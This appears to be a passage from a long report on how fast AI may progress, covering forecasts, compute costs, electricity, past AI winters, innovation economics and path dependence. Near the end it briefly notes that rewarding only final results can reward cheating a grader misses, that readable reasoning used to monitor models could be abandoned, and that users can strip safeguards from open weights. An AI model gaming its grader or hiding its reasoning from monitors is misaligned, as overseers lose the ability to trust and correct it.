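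AI's judgement looked less impressive in METR's November tests. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI ability and found none of them useful. The results are compatible, because a model can be good at choosing the next step towards a known goal and bad at deciding what to measure. But the difference is worrying for AI safety, because if AI speeds up the search for better algorithms and contributes little to new ways of testing models, capability research will accelerate and safety research will not keep up.

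Forecasters have changed their estimates of how fast AI will progress several times in one year. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid 2028.

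The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the dates only slightly. But it pointed out that forecasts based on time horizons have a serious weakness, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

A much larger change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI will become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI. Previously, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

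Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters convert to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone.

A speed-up of 1.7 times is large, but it doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. If we treat it as an increase in research effort and spread it evenly over the same 16 points, it comes to about 3% a point, far below the 15% threshold. If nearly all of it came in the last four points, it would be about 14% a point, just under the threshold. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on when the speed-up began and on a figure with a wide margin of error.

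Forecasters in an August 2025 pilot study were much more cautious. Bengio and colleagues report that the median AI specialist gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would soon happen in two, while the median skilled general forecaster gave 8%. Both groups answered before the latest evidence came out, so their caution deserves less weight now.

### Money, electricity and local opposition

Until AI can sustain its own progress, somebody has to pay for more compute each year. The largest training runs cost about $500 million by early 2026, and Bengio and colleagues expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending, so the growth of compute depends on what investors expect AI to earn later.

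Those expectations may prove too high. Bengio and colleagues noted that many businesses were struggling to adopt AI, and warned that AI companies might sharply cut investment if it failed to generate revenue. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

A financial crisis would threaten the growth of compute much more than the existing stock. If investors lost confidence, raising money for new computers would become more expensive, but the existing ones would still work. Debt adds a further risk, because lenders expect payment on time even if customers are slow to arrive. In October 2025, for example, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged a joint venture worth about $27 billion with the investment firm Blue Owl to build a data centre in Louisiana. If such projects failed, their creditors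 could sell the buildings and chips to someone else, as happened to much of the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid before the crash of 2001.

Electricity could also limit growth. Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana alone may need more than 2 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median expert forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

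The supply of power affects the growth of compute. Suppose, for example, that the world's data centres used 500 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use 1,000 in 2030, with AI facilities accounting for three-quarters of the increase.

Even with a doubling, AI computing capacity would probably grow more slowly than it has recently. The world's capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI facilities used between 60 and 150 terawatt-hours in 2025, and chips do 40% more calculation per unit of electricity each year (close to the recent trend), the extra electricity would allow AI compute to grow only about twofold a year until 2030. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, that would stretch a 7-month doubling time to about 12 months.

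A single laboratory could still increase its computing power faster than the world does by buying a larger share of the chips. Bengio and colleagues thought the largest training runs could keep growing at their current rate until 2030 despite limits on power and chip production, as long as investment continued. Those runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of homes.

People who live near proposed data centres have also stopped some of them. The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, counted at least 20 American projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. By comparison, OpenAI alone has announced plans to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure, according to Bengio and colleagues. Companies may also have built some of the cancelled capacity elsewhere. But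 opposition could do more damage if it moved from local planning meetings to national politics.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods that researchers call AI winters. The first followed early promises that researchers couldn't keep. In 1966 an American government committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for the research largely ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI for the British government, which then stopped funding most AI research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, made cuts soon afterwards.

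The second winter followed a commercial boom. Companies in the 1980s bought expert systems, programs that applied thousands of hand-written rules to problems such as choosing the parts for a computer. Some saved their owners a lot of money, but specialists had to keep revising the rules. Many of the programs ran on expensive machines built for AI, and the market for those machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them. DARPA cut its spending again at about the same time.

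The field lost little important knowledge in either AI winter, and research continued on a smaller scale. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method laboratories still use to train neural networks. Within a few years, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to read handwritten digits. These researchers needed little money, because one computer was enough to test an important idea.

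Today's AI has far more users and revenue than expert systems did. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026, so a collapse like that of the 1970s, when a few officials could end most of the funding, is much less likely. But frontier research has become far more expensive. A small group could once keep neural network research going on a university budget, but no university could pay for a $10 billion training run. A crash might therefore harm existing AI less than the earlier winters did but set back the development of better systems more.

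Researchers would also start from a much stronger position. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary commercial agents a research field but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced so much research that the two expected to need months to review it fully. Even if models stopped improving, people could get more results by running more agents, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling five- to tenfold a year.

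Gusev and Bernal Neira also note that sceptics have been predicting a plateau for years, including in 2022, and that every one of those predictions has been wrong so far. That is a good reason to distrust the next one. But spending was rising steeply throughout, so the sceptics' record is weaker evidence of what would happen if spending fell.

### Four possibilities for 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has described four ways AI might develop by 2030. Bengio and colleagues included them in their February 2026 report and considered all four plausible.

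| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What leads there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Current methods reach their limits, or investment drops | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can correct its own errors but struggles to learn new skills | Returns diminish, and investors spend less | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
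| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | Compute and data keep growing, and new algorithms help | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Parts of this table are already out of date. By May 2026, METR was struggling to measure the best models' horizons with its tests, so a stall now would leave AI well above the level in the OECD's stall scenario. Which of the middle two scenarios happens depends mostly on money and electricity, and OpenAI's spending projections suggest that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. But evidence on AI research suggests that progress could speed up even as compute growth slows, at least for a few years, if AI keeps getting better at research. A complete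 stall before 2030 looks the least likely of the four scenarios, because compute growth and AI's improvement at research would both have to stop.

Moore's law is an odd example of progress that continues on its own, since the industry needed 18 times as much research to keep it going. Progress can also stall for economic reasons. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, when its airlines retired it because it cost too much to run. Too few people would pay for the extra speed, even though engineers had not reached a physical limit. Something similar happened to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew even though it improved on its predecessors by about as much as its extra compute should have allowed.

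## Institutions that keep innovation going and interests that block it

A country can fund a lot of research and still fall behind. The Soviet Union spent more on research than the United States during the Cold War and had more scientists, as the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey notes in Science|Business' *US and China risk technological stagnation*. The idea production function can't explain why the Soviet Union still fell behind, because it measures how much research people do and leaves out who decides what they work on. Several economists and historians think institutions explain it, especially whether people who would lose from a new technology have the power to block it.

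### Knowing why and knowing how

Joel Mokyr divides useful knowledge into prescriptive knowledge of how to do something and propositional knowledge of why it works. Until the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly had recipes without explanations. The British navy, for example, knew that lemon juice prevented scurvy but not why, so it couldn't tell that limes were a poor substitute. Explanations also save effort by showing which projects are hopeless, such as building a perpetual motion machine.

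In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurements and repeatable experiments, and scientific and practical knowledge started to improve each other. *From stagnation to sustained growth* gives the example of the steam engine, which engineers improved using new research on atmospheric pressure. Steelmakers also did better once they understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron.

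For this to happen, scholars and makers had to talk to each other. Mokyr (2017), in *Bottom-up or top-down?*, describes how the ironmaker Henry Cort, who had no scientific training, consulted the leading scientist Joseph Black. Britain also had many craftsmen who could fill in what written instructions left out. But Mokyr thinks that without new science, craftsmen would eventually have run out of improvements to make, as he believes happened in the Middle East and South Asia.

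Scholars had little financial reason to share what they found, since anyone who hears an idea can use it for free. Mokyr attributes their sharing to the Republic of Letters, a network of European scholars who exchanged books and letters across borders. Its members gave credit to whoever published a discovery first, and the reputation this earned could bring a pension or a post at a royal court.

AI researchers are much better at training capable models than at explaining how they work. On Mokyr's account, this should eventually slow them down, though it hasn't yet. AI might supply some of the missing explanations. The economist Anna Dreber Almenberg told the Stockholm School of Economics that AI could lead to more sustained growth if people use it to expand scientific understanding.

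### Cardwell's law

The historian Donald Cardwell noticed that no country stays highly inventive for long, a pattern known as Cardwell's law and discussed in HumanProgress' *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free*. Joel Mokyr attributes the pattern to politics. His explanation doesn't depend on his claim, in a 1993 essay excerpted in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012), that technology is the only source of growth that doesn't run into diminishing returns. The history of Moore's law makes that claim hard to accept.

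Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, simulated a struggle between innovators and groups that try to suppress innovation because they expect to lose from it. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy always ended up in permanent stagnation, because even a small yearly risk accumulates. For example, if opponents have a 1% chance each year of stopping innovation permanently, it has a 37% chance of surviving for a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving for five.

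When Mokyr simulated several competing economies, progress did not have to end, even though each economy would have stagnated on its own. If every state independently blocks a given idea half the time, two states will both block it a quarter of the time, and ten states will all block it about a thousandth of the time.

Early modern Europe was divided into many rival states. Galileo, whose work the Catholic Church had banned, published his last great book in Leiden in 1638. The philosopher Julien La Mettrie offended people in France and then in the Netherlands before finding a post at the Prussian court. Mokyr gives European rulers only a little credit for tolerance. He thinks they failed to suppress new ideas mostly because they were too busy fighting one another to coordinate.

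Rulers also feared that rivals would adopt what they had rejected. In *Creative Forces* (Reason, 1993), Mokyr called competition between states "a guarantee against such oppression", which was too strong. In 2017 he called Europe's political division "far from a sufficient condition" for lasting progress, and in a VoxEU article he acknowledges that the Indian subcontinent is a difficulty for the theory. Europe also had the Republic of Letters, an international network of scholars, so scholars who fled abroad could keep their reputations. This fits the laboratory finding that groups invent most when they are partly connected.

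### Why successful innovators turn against the next ones

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the 2025 Nobel prize, built a mathematical model of creative destruction in 1992. In the model, a company invents a better product, patents it and earns a monopoly profit. That profit gives other companies a reason to invent something better, and one of them eventually takes over the market. In the United States, more than 10% of companies close each year and about as many open.

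In a simplified version of the model, the value of being the leader is

V = P / (r + d)

P is the leader's yearly profit, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which rivals displace leaders. The table assumes a yearly profit of $100 million and an interest rate of 5%.

| Rate of displacement per year | Value of being the leader |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 million |
| 20% | $400 million |
| 45% | $200 million |

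When companies do more research, they displace one another faster, which makes the lead less valuable and discourages some of them from investing. The amount of research settles where this discouragement balances the incentive to take the lead.

The same numbers show why leading companies resist change. A company that faces a 20% rate of displacement would gain $600 million by cutting it to 5%. It could try to do this by inventing the next product itself, but lobbying may be cheaper. Frey also describes "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a promising rival to shut it down. Some leading companies even hold back their own inventions to protect their position. In his Chicago Booth interview, Frey suggested that this was why Google hesitated to launch generative AI.

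In Aghion and Howitt's model, innovation can be too slow or too fast. Companies ignore the benefit to later inventors who build on their work, so they may do too little research. But a company with a slightly better product can capture a rival's entire profit, so it may spend more on the improvement than society gains. If this reasoning applies to AI, laboratories will tend to overinvest in small improvements to their models and underinvest in safety methods, which rivals can copy and which win few customers.

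### Exploring and scaling up

Frey (2025) summarises the theory in his book *How Progress Ends* in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*. Decentralised systems are good at exploring because many people can try different ideas when nobody knows which will work. Centralised systems are good at scaling up a technology that already works. Countries stall when they need to switch from one system to the other and can't.

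In McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, Frey gives the example of a Soviet aircraft engineer, who could ask the army for money and then perhaps a few other bodies. If they all refused, the project ended. Google survived one investor's famous rejection because others funded it. Suppose that each funder decides independently and has a 10% chance of recognising a good but strange idea. The idea then has a 27% chance of finding support with three funders and a 96% chance with thirty. This advantage disappears if all thirty follow the same fashion.

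Central planning served the Soviet Union fairly well while it was adopting known industrial methods. According to *Why Soviet Growth Rates Peaked in the 1950s*, output per worker grew by 3% a year in the 1930s and 6% a year in the 1950s. Total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital, grew by 2.8% a year in the 1950s. Its growth slowed in each following decade and turned negative in the 1980s.

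By then the frontier had moved to computers. Nikita Khrushchev had tried to create a Soviet Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, but government officials controlled its research. In Silicon Valley, engineers moved between start-ups that were trying many things at once. By 1986 the United States had about 1.3 million mainframes and minicomputers, and the Soviet Union had about 10,000. Soviet engineers still knew how to make things, so progress had stalled rather than reversed.

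Japan stalled from a much stronger position. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. Japanese companies could own shares in their suppliers, which helped them exchange knowledge. They concentrated on refining products that others had invented. About two-thirds of their research went into better production processes, while American companies put most of theirs into new products. When software became more important than hardware in the 1990s, the conglomerates that had coordinated this refinement kept newcomers out.

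In Frey's account, the United States did better partly because its government had restrained its dominant companies. Under pressure from an antitrust case, IBM began selling software separately from its computers, which opened a market for companies like Microsoft. The government also broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly, before the internet became a commercial network.

### How well the cases support the theory

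Frey's theory gives no clear way to tell in advance when a country needs to switch between exploring and scaling up. FEPS's *No guide for the future* makes this criticism, and Gardiner (2025), in a review with the same title as Frey's book, *How Progress Ends*, doubts that the theory is precise enough to test. Waber, in *A Decent Book that Could Have Been Great*, complains that Frey uses cartels to explain both Germany's fast growth and the United States' slow growth. Frey could answer that cartels help a country scale up but stop it from exploring. He would then need to show which of the two a country needed without looking at how well it did.

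The cases also have other explanations. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union spent about 15% to 17% of its national income on defence, roughly three times the American share. Japan's property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s, and its population was ageing. Centralisation also doesn't explain the timing very well, since rapid growth lasted about a decade in the Soviet Union but three or four decades in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

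A more radical objection is that the Soviet boom never happened. The Claremont Review of Books' *Freedom and the Future* dismisses most of the growth figures as party claims. This probably goes too far, because American analysts who rebuilt the Soviet accounts during the Cold War still found growth, though much less than the official figures showed.

Monopolies can also fund exploratory research. Jewell, in *Book Review*, points out that AT&T's protected monopoly paid for decades of long-term research at Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor. But the government had to step in before other companies could make full use of the transistor. A legal settlement made AT&T license its patents to them, which helped the transistor spread.

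China is the most important test of Frey's theory, because he expects tighter party control to hold it back. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) notes that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index that year, overtaking Germany and Japan, and rivals the United States in AI publications and patents. Frey replies that officials aim for high patent counts and have filled the registries with filings of little value. He also regards China's success in electric cars and solar power as scaling up existing technologies, which his theory allows. He would find Chinese leadership in new AI methods much harder to explain.

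### Concentration and secrecy in AI

In 2025 Frey worried that AI was becoming too concentrated to keep improving. He wrote that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70% of the commercial market for language models and that Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialised chips used to train them. He also cited a score of about 5% on the ARC reasoning test as evidence that bigger models were not enough.

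The ARC figure was out of date before the article appeared. OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% on the test in December 2024, and ARC Prize, which runs it, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on a harder version. Frey was partly right, because o3 relied on new training methods as well as size. But those methods came from a leading laboratory, and his theory implies they should come from outsiders. His claim that language models default to consensus also looks weak now that an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

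Creative destruction has also been fast in the AI market. OpenAI overtook Google using the transformer, a design that Google's researchers had invented. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, then caught up with OpenAI. American business in general still renews itself more than European business does. The five largest American companies are 39 years old on average, while those in France and Germany are over 100, according to the Asian Century Institute's *Technology, Innovation, And The Fate Of Nations* (2026).

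Newcomers now face much higher costs, though. A new laboratory needs billions of dollars for training, and the most likely investors include the companies it hopes to displace. Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic. Rules meant to slow AI could make entry even harder, because large companies can more easily afford to comply with safety laws. Frey warned that incumbents may capture such barriers and keep them in place for a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain commercially from limits that kept challengers out, so how they design those limits deserves scrutiny, though the dangers they describe may still be real.

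Laboratories have also become more secretive. OpenAI could use the transformer because Google published it in 2017. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and could hold back important papers on generative AI for six months. AI developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the later edition included some new questions and companies.

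In Mokyr's terms, AI researchers are moving from a system that rewarded publishing to one that pays them to keep secrets. People who change jobs still take their know-how with them, especially in California, where courts rarely enforce agreements that bar staff from joining competitors. But this spreads knowledge among the few companies that can afford to hire them. Less of it reaches university researchers, who could check whether a laboratory's safety methods work if they knew what those methods were.

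Chinese companies have kept part of the field open by publishing their models' weights. Frey told Chicago Booth that they had to choose this strategy because they were behind, and that it might undercut companies that charge for closed models. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the strongest American models by some months. Open weights make it harder for any one company to stop progress, but they also make mistakes harder to correct, because a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards.

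### When governments restrict research

American limits on chip exports have slowed Chinese laboratories without stopping them. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's innovation paradox* reports that the limits pushed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, towards less powerful chips and more efficient methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. China has also imposed restrictions of its own, and its universities have cut back their work with American scientists. Frey thinks this cutback will do more damage than censorship, because Chinese researchers can still read foreign papers but depend on training and collaboration abroad.

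In early December 2026, the United States government reportedly tried to slow research at two of the country's leading AI laboratories. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the National Security Agency wanted the companies to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. In it, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

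The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

This is a strong argument against a long pause by two companies, but a weaker one against a short pause. If other laboratories are six months behind, a pause could give banks and software companies six months to replace vulnerable codes before attackers find the same weaknesses. But they can use that time only if someone tells them what to replace and researchers have better codes to offer, so a pause that also stopped defensive work could waste it.

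### Could anyone stop AI progress?

Mokyr's simulation offers the best theoretical case that AI progress is hard to stop. If one laboratory gives up, others can hire its staff, and if one country bans the research, its rivals have a reason to continue. A global slowdown would require countries to coordinate in a way that Europe's rulers never did against heretics.

AI has fewer independent competitors than that comparison suggests. Only the United States and China have many laboratories near the frontier, and two governments can agree more easily than ten. The laboratories also share suppliers. Almost all of them need chips from TSMC, so competition among them wouldn't help much if a war stopped TSMC's factories.

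Even if competition keeps AI capabilities advancing, it may weaken safety. A laboratory that skips a month of testing can release its model a month earlier, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Competition helps safety when customers can notice unsafe behavior, such as a model deleting their files. It helps much less with rare disasters, because customers can't notice them before they happen.

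Frey's view would look wrong if the same few companies dominated AI for another decade and kept producing new methods, or if Chinese laboratories took the lead under tight party control. The opposing view would look wrong if the United States and China agreed on limits and no third country broke them, or if research slowed everywhere while many well-funded rivals were still competing. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of how much restraint competition allows. If rivals use the time to take its customers, other laboratories will probably be less willing to wait. If they adopt similar delays, competition limits restraint less than the theory implies.

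## When early technical choices last

Competition can keep a technology advancing along a path that somebody chose for reasons that no longer apply. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart, because the engineer George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway with that spacing near Newcastle and used it again for early modern railways. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that most engineers have preferred a wider gauge. Economists call a process path-dependent when early events, including accidents, shape the outcome long after their causes are gone.

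Path dependence is different from persistence. A locomotive may stay in service for decades because it still works and is already paid for, but it eventually wears out. None of the original track or carriages is still in use, but the gauge survives because new carriages have to fit the existing track and new track has to fit the existing carriages. In AI, an old model that people still run has persisted, while a training method carried over to each new model could be path-dependent.

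### How an early lead can decide the outcome

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After many draws the share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending in the majority. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, drawing another red one raises red's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

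Both colours usually survive in this urn, but one takes over almost completely if its chance of being drawn rises faster than its share. The economist Brian Arthur showed how something similar could happen in a market. He set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published its best-known version in 1989. In the model, people arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

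In the 1989 figures, which Puffert reproduces, each person initially values their favourite of two technologies, A and B, at 10 and the other at 8. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never catches up. The next person to arrive is equally likely to prefer either technology, so the lead changes at random until one technology is more than 20 ahead, which takes about 440 adoptions on average. A technology that gets 10 ahead has a 74% chance of winning, although neither is better overall.

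The result depends on technologies becoming more useful as more people adopt them. But hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as people use up the best sites for dams. When competing technologies become more expensive with use, people turn to whichever is less used, and both survive.

Arthur's model can also produce a bad outcome. Suppose everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth 4 but gains 0.3. Everyone chooses A because it is worth more when they choose. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had chosen it.

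Somebody could pay new adopters to choose B until enough people used it that others would choose it without payment. The table shows the cost, assuming that existing users keep A.

| People already using A | New adopters to pay | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 63 |
| 30 | 30 | 140 |
| 60 | 40 | 246 |
| 90 | 50 | 383 |

Waiting until 90 people have adopted A makes the switch six times as expensive. A small subsidy would then achieve nothing, because the first person to choose B would need a subsidy of at least 15.

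### The QWERTY dispute

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) used the typewriter keyboard to argue that early technical choices can last. Christopher Sholes, an American printer, had rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. The machine sold badly at first, and Americans probably owned only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors soon made typewriters without type bars, some with a more sensible keyboard on which the letters in the main row were enough to spell over 70% of English words.

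Touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Offices had a reason to buy QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, and new typists had a reason to learn it because offices had the machines. It was easier for manufacturers to change their keyboards than for typists to relearn their skill, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

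August Dvorak and a colleague patented an alternative to the QWERTY keyboard layout in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments in which the faster keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported increase in production at about 74%, but there is good reason to distrust the figure because Dvorak was the Navy's efficiency expert at the time. The federal government announced another experiment in 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY.

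In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. If the advantage is 5% and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist must type for about 2,100 hours to recover that time. That is nearly six years at an hour a day, so most people have a sensible reason not to switch.

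Liebowitz and Margolis had a weaker answer to David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but they did not show that any did so when touch typing was new. David may therefore be right that early history decided the outcome, even though the outcome did little harm.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three claims that people often treat as one. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. The direction of clock hands is an example, since Arthur notes that the hands of some early clocks turned anticlockwise. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people could have chosen a better option and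 knew enough to do so, but didn't.

Liebowitz and Margolis think only the third kind would show that markets had failed, and they doubt it happens much, because whoever owns the better technology can profit from correcting the mistake. In the table above, B's owner could spend 63 to attract the first 20 users and recover the money from later ones. An apparent accident may also have a good explanation. VHS had a larger cassette than Sony's Betamax and could hold longer recordings, but some people attributed its win in the video recorder market to luck.

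Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. This is good evidence that people can abandon a bad standard when they can see which option is better, but weaker evidence about new technologies, whose long-term merits nobody knows yet.

Puffert similarly replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that the owner of B won't subsidise it if nobody expects it to become the better technology. A training method whose dangers appear only in very capable AI systems would be a second-degree case, and it could do just as much damage. The profit motive for replacing it would also be weak, as it is for safety methods generally.

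### Coal wagons and nuclear reactors

British railways kept using very small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports research by Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society about 24% a year on the investment. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law made railways either carry them or pay heavy compensation. Railways would also have saved little until most of the wagons had changed. They replaced the wagons only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

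Reactor design is a closer parallel to AI, though the evidence of harm is weaker. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Robin Cowan (1990) attributes their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development. The United States adapted the design from submarines and hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War, when demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology had political value. Engineers then learned from each reactor they built, which made it sensible to build another of the same kind. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed more likely to dominate.

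Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) states that this early commitment blocked designs that were both safer and more economical, but no one can show this. Cowan argues that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much, but they never were. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, yet chose light water for the station that opened at Sizewell in 1995. That choice counts against gas cooling being clearly superior, although by then Britain could also draw on other countries' experience with light water.

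### The hardware lottery

AI researchers also work with chips and software that suit some ideas better than others. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this problem the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it fits the available tools, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had many of the main ideas by the 1980s, but a neural network needs huge numbers of simple calculations, and ordinary processors did most of them one after another. Chips designed for video-game graphics could do thousands at once. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats with a project a year later that did the same task using two processor cores and four graphics chips.

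The transformer, the design behind most language models, then became dominant partly because it made better use of those graphics chips. Earlier language models processed one word at a time, which left much of the chip idle, while a transformer can process all the words in a passage together during training. Its success gave chipmakers a reason to adapt their products to it, and in 2022 Nvidia announced a chip with special features for transformers. This is Arthur's feedback loop, because each transformer trained makes the next one cheaper than an untried alternative.

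Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a proposed method for recognising images that ran poorly on existing chips. When an idea fails on chips that don't suit it, researchers can't easily tell whether the problem lies in the idea or the chip. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and few companies would commit that much money and time to an unproven method.

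The same uncertainty makes the theory hard to test, since we don't know how good the losing ideas would have become. Companies also change their hardware when the reward is large enough, as Google did when it designed its own chips for neural networks. Inventors can also adapt their ideas to existing hardware. Mamba, a 2023 alternative to the transformer, uses software written to run fast on graphics chips. If AI makes it cheaper to write software and design chips, researchers will be able to test more alternatives fairly. Until then, a design that is easier for people to understand or check could fall behind only because it runs slowly on today's chips.

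### Which safety choices would be expensive to change?

Many AI models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people look for signs of dangerous plans. Developers could find this practice easy to abandon, because a word carries far less information than the thousands of numbers a model uses internally, and a company might get better results by letting the model reason in those numbers. Returning to readable reasoning would mean training new models and giving up any performance the company had gained.

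Reinforcement learning is much more deeply established. Developers usually reward a model for its final result, which can also reward cheating that the grader misses. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported better results on maths problems from checking each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards for its R1 model, found them hard to use on a large scale, and mainly rewarded final answers instead. Laboratories have since built large collections of tasks with automatic graders. A laboratory that switched would have to replace much of this work and might have weaker models for a while. But as with VHS, rewarding final results may have won because it was more practical.

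A developer can easily change how it releases its next model, though it can't take back weights it has already published. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months because of concerns about misuse, then published the weights. But the next year it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers.

Standards for connecting AI agents to other software are the closest parallel to QWERTY. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about five months. The first version had no standard way to control who could use a connected service, but a revision added one four months later, in March 2025. Corrections can be harder when they come late. Email's main protocol dates from 1982 and doesn't verify the sender, and engineers have spent decades adding checks that work with existing systems.

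### Changing the order of arrival

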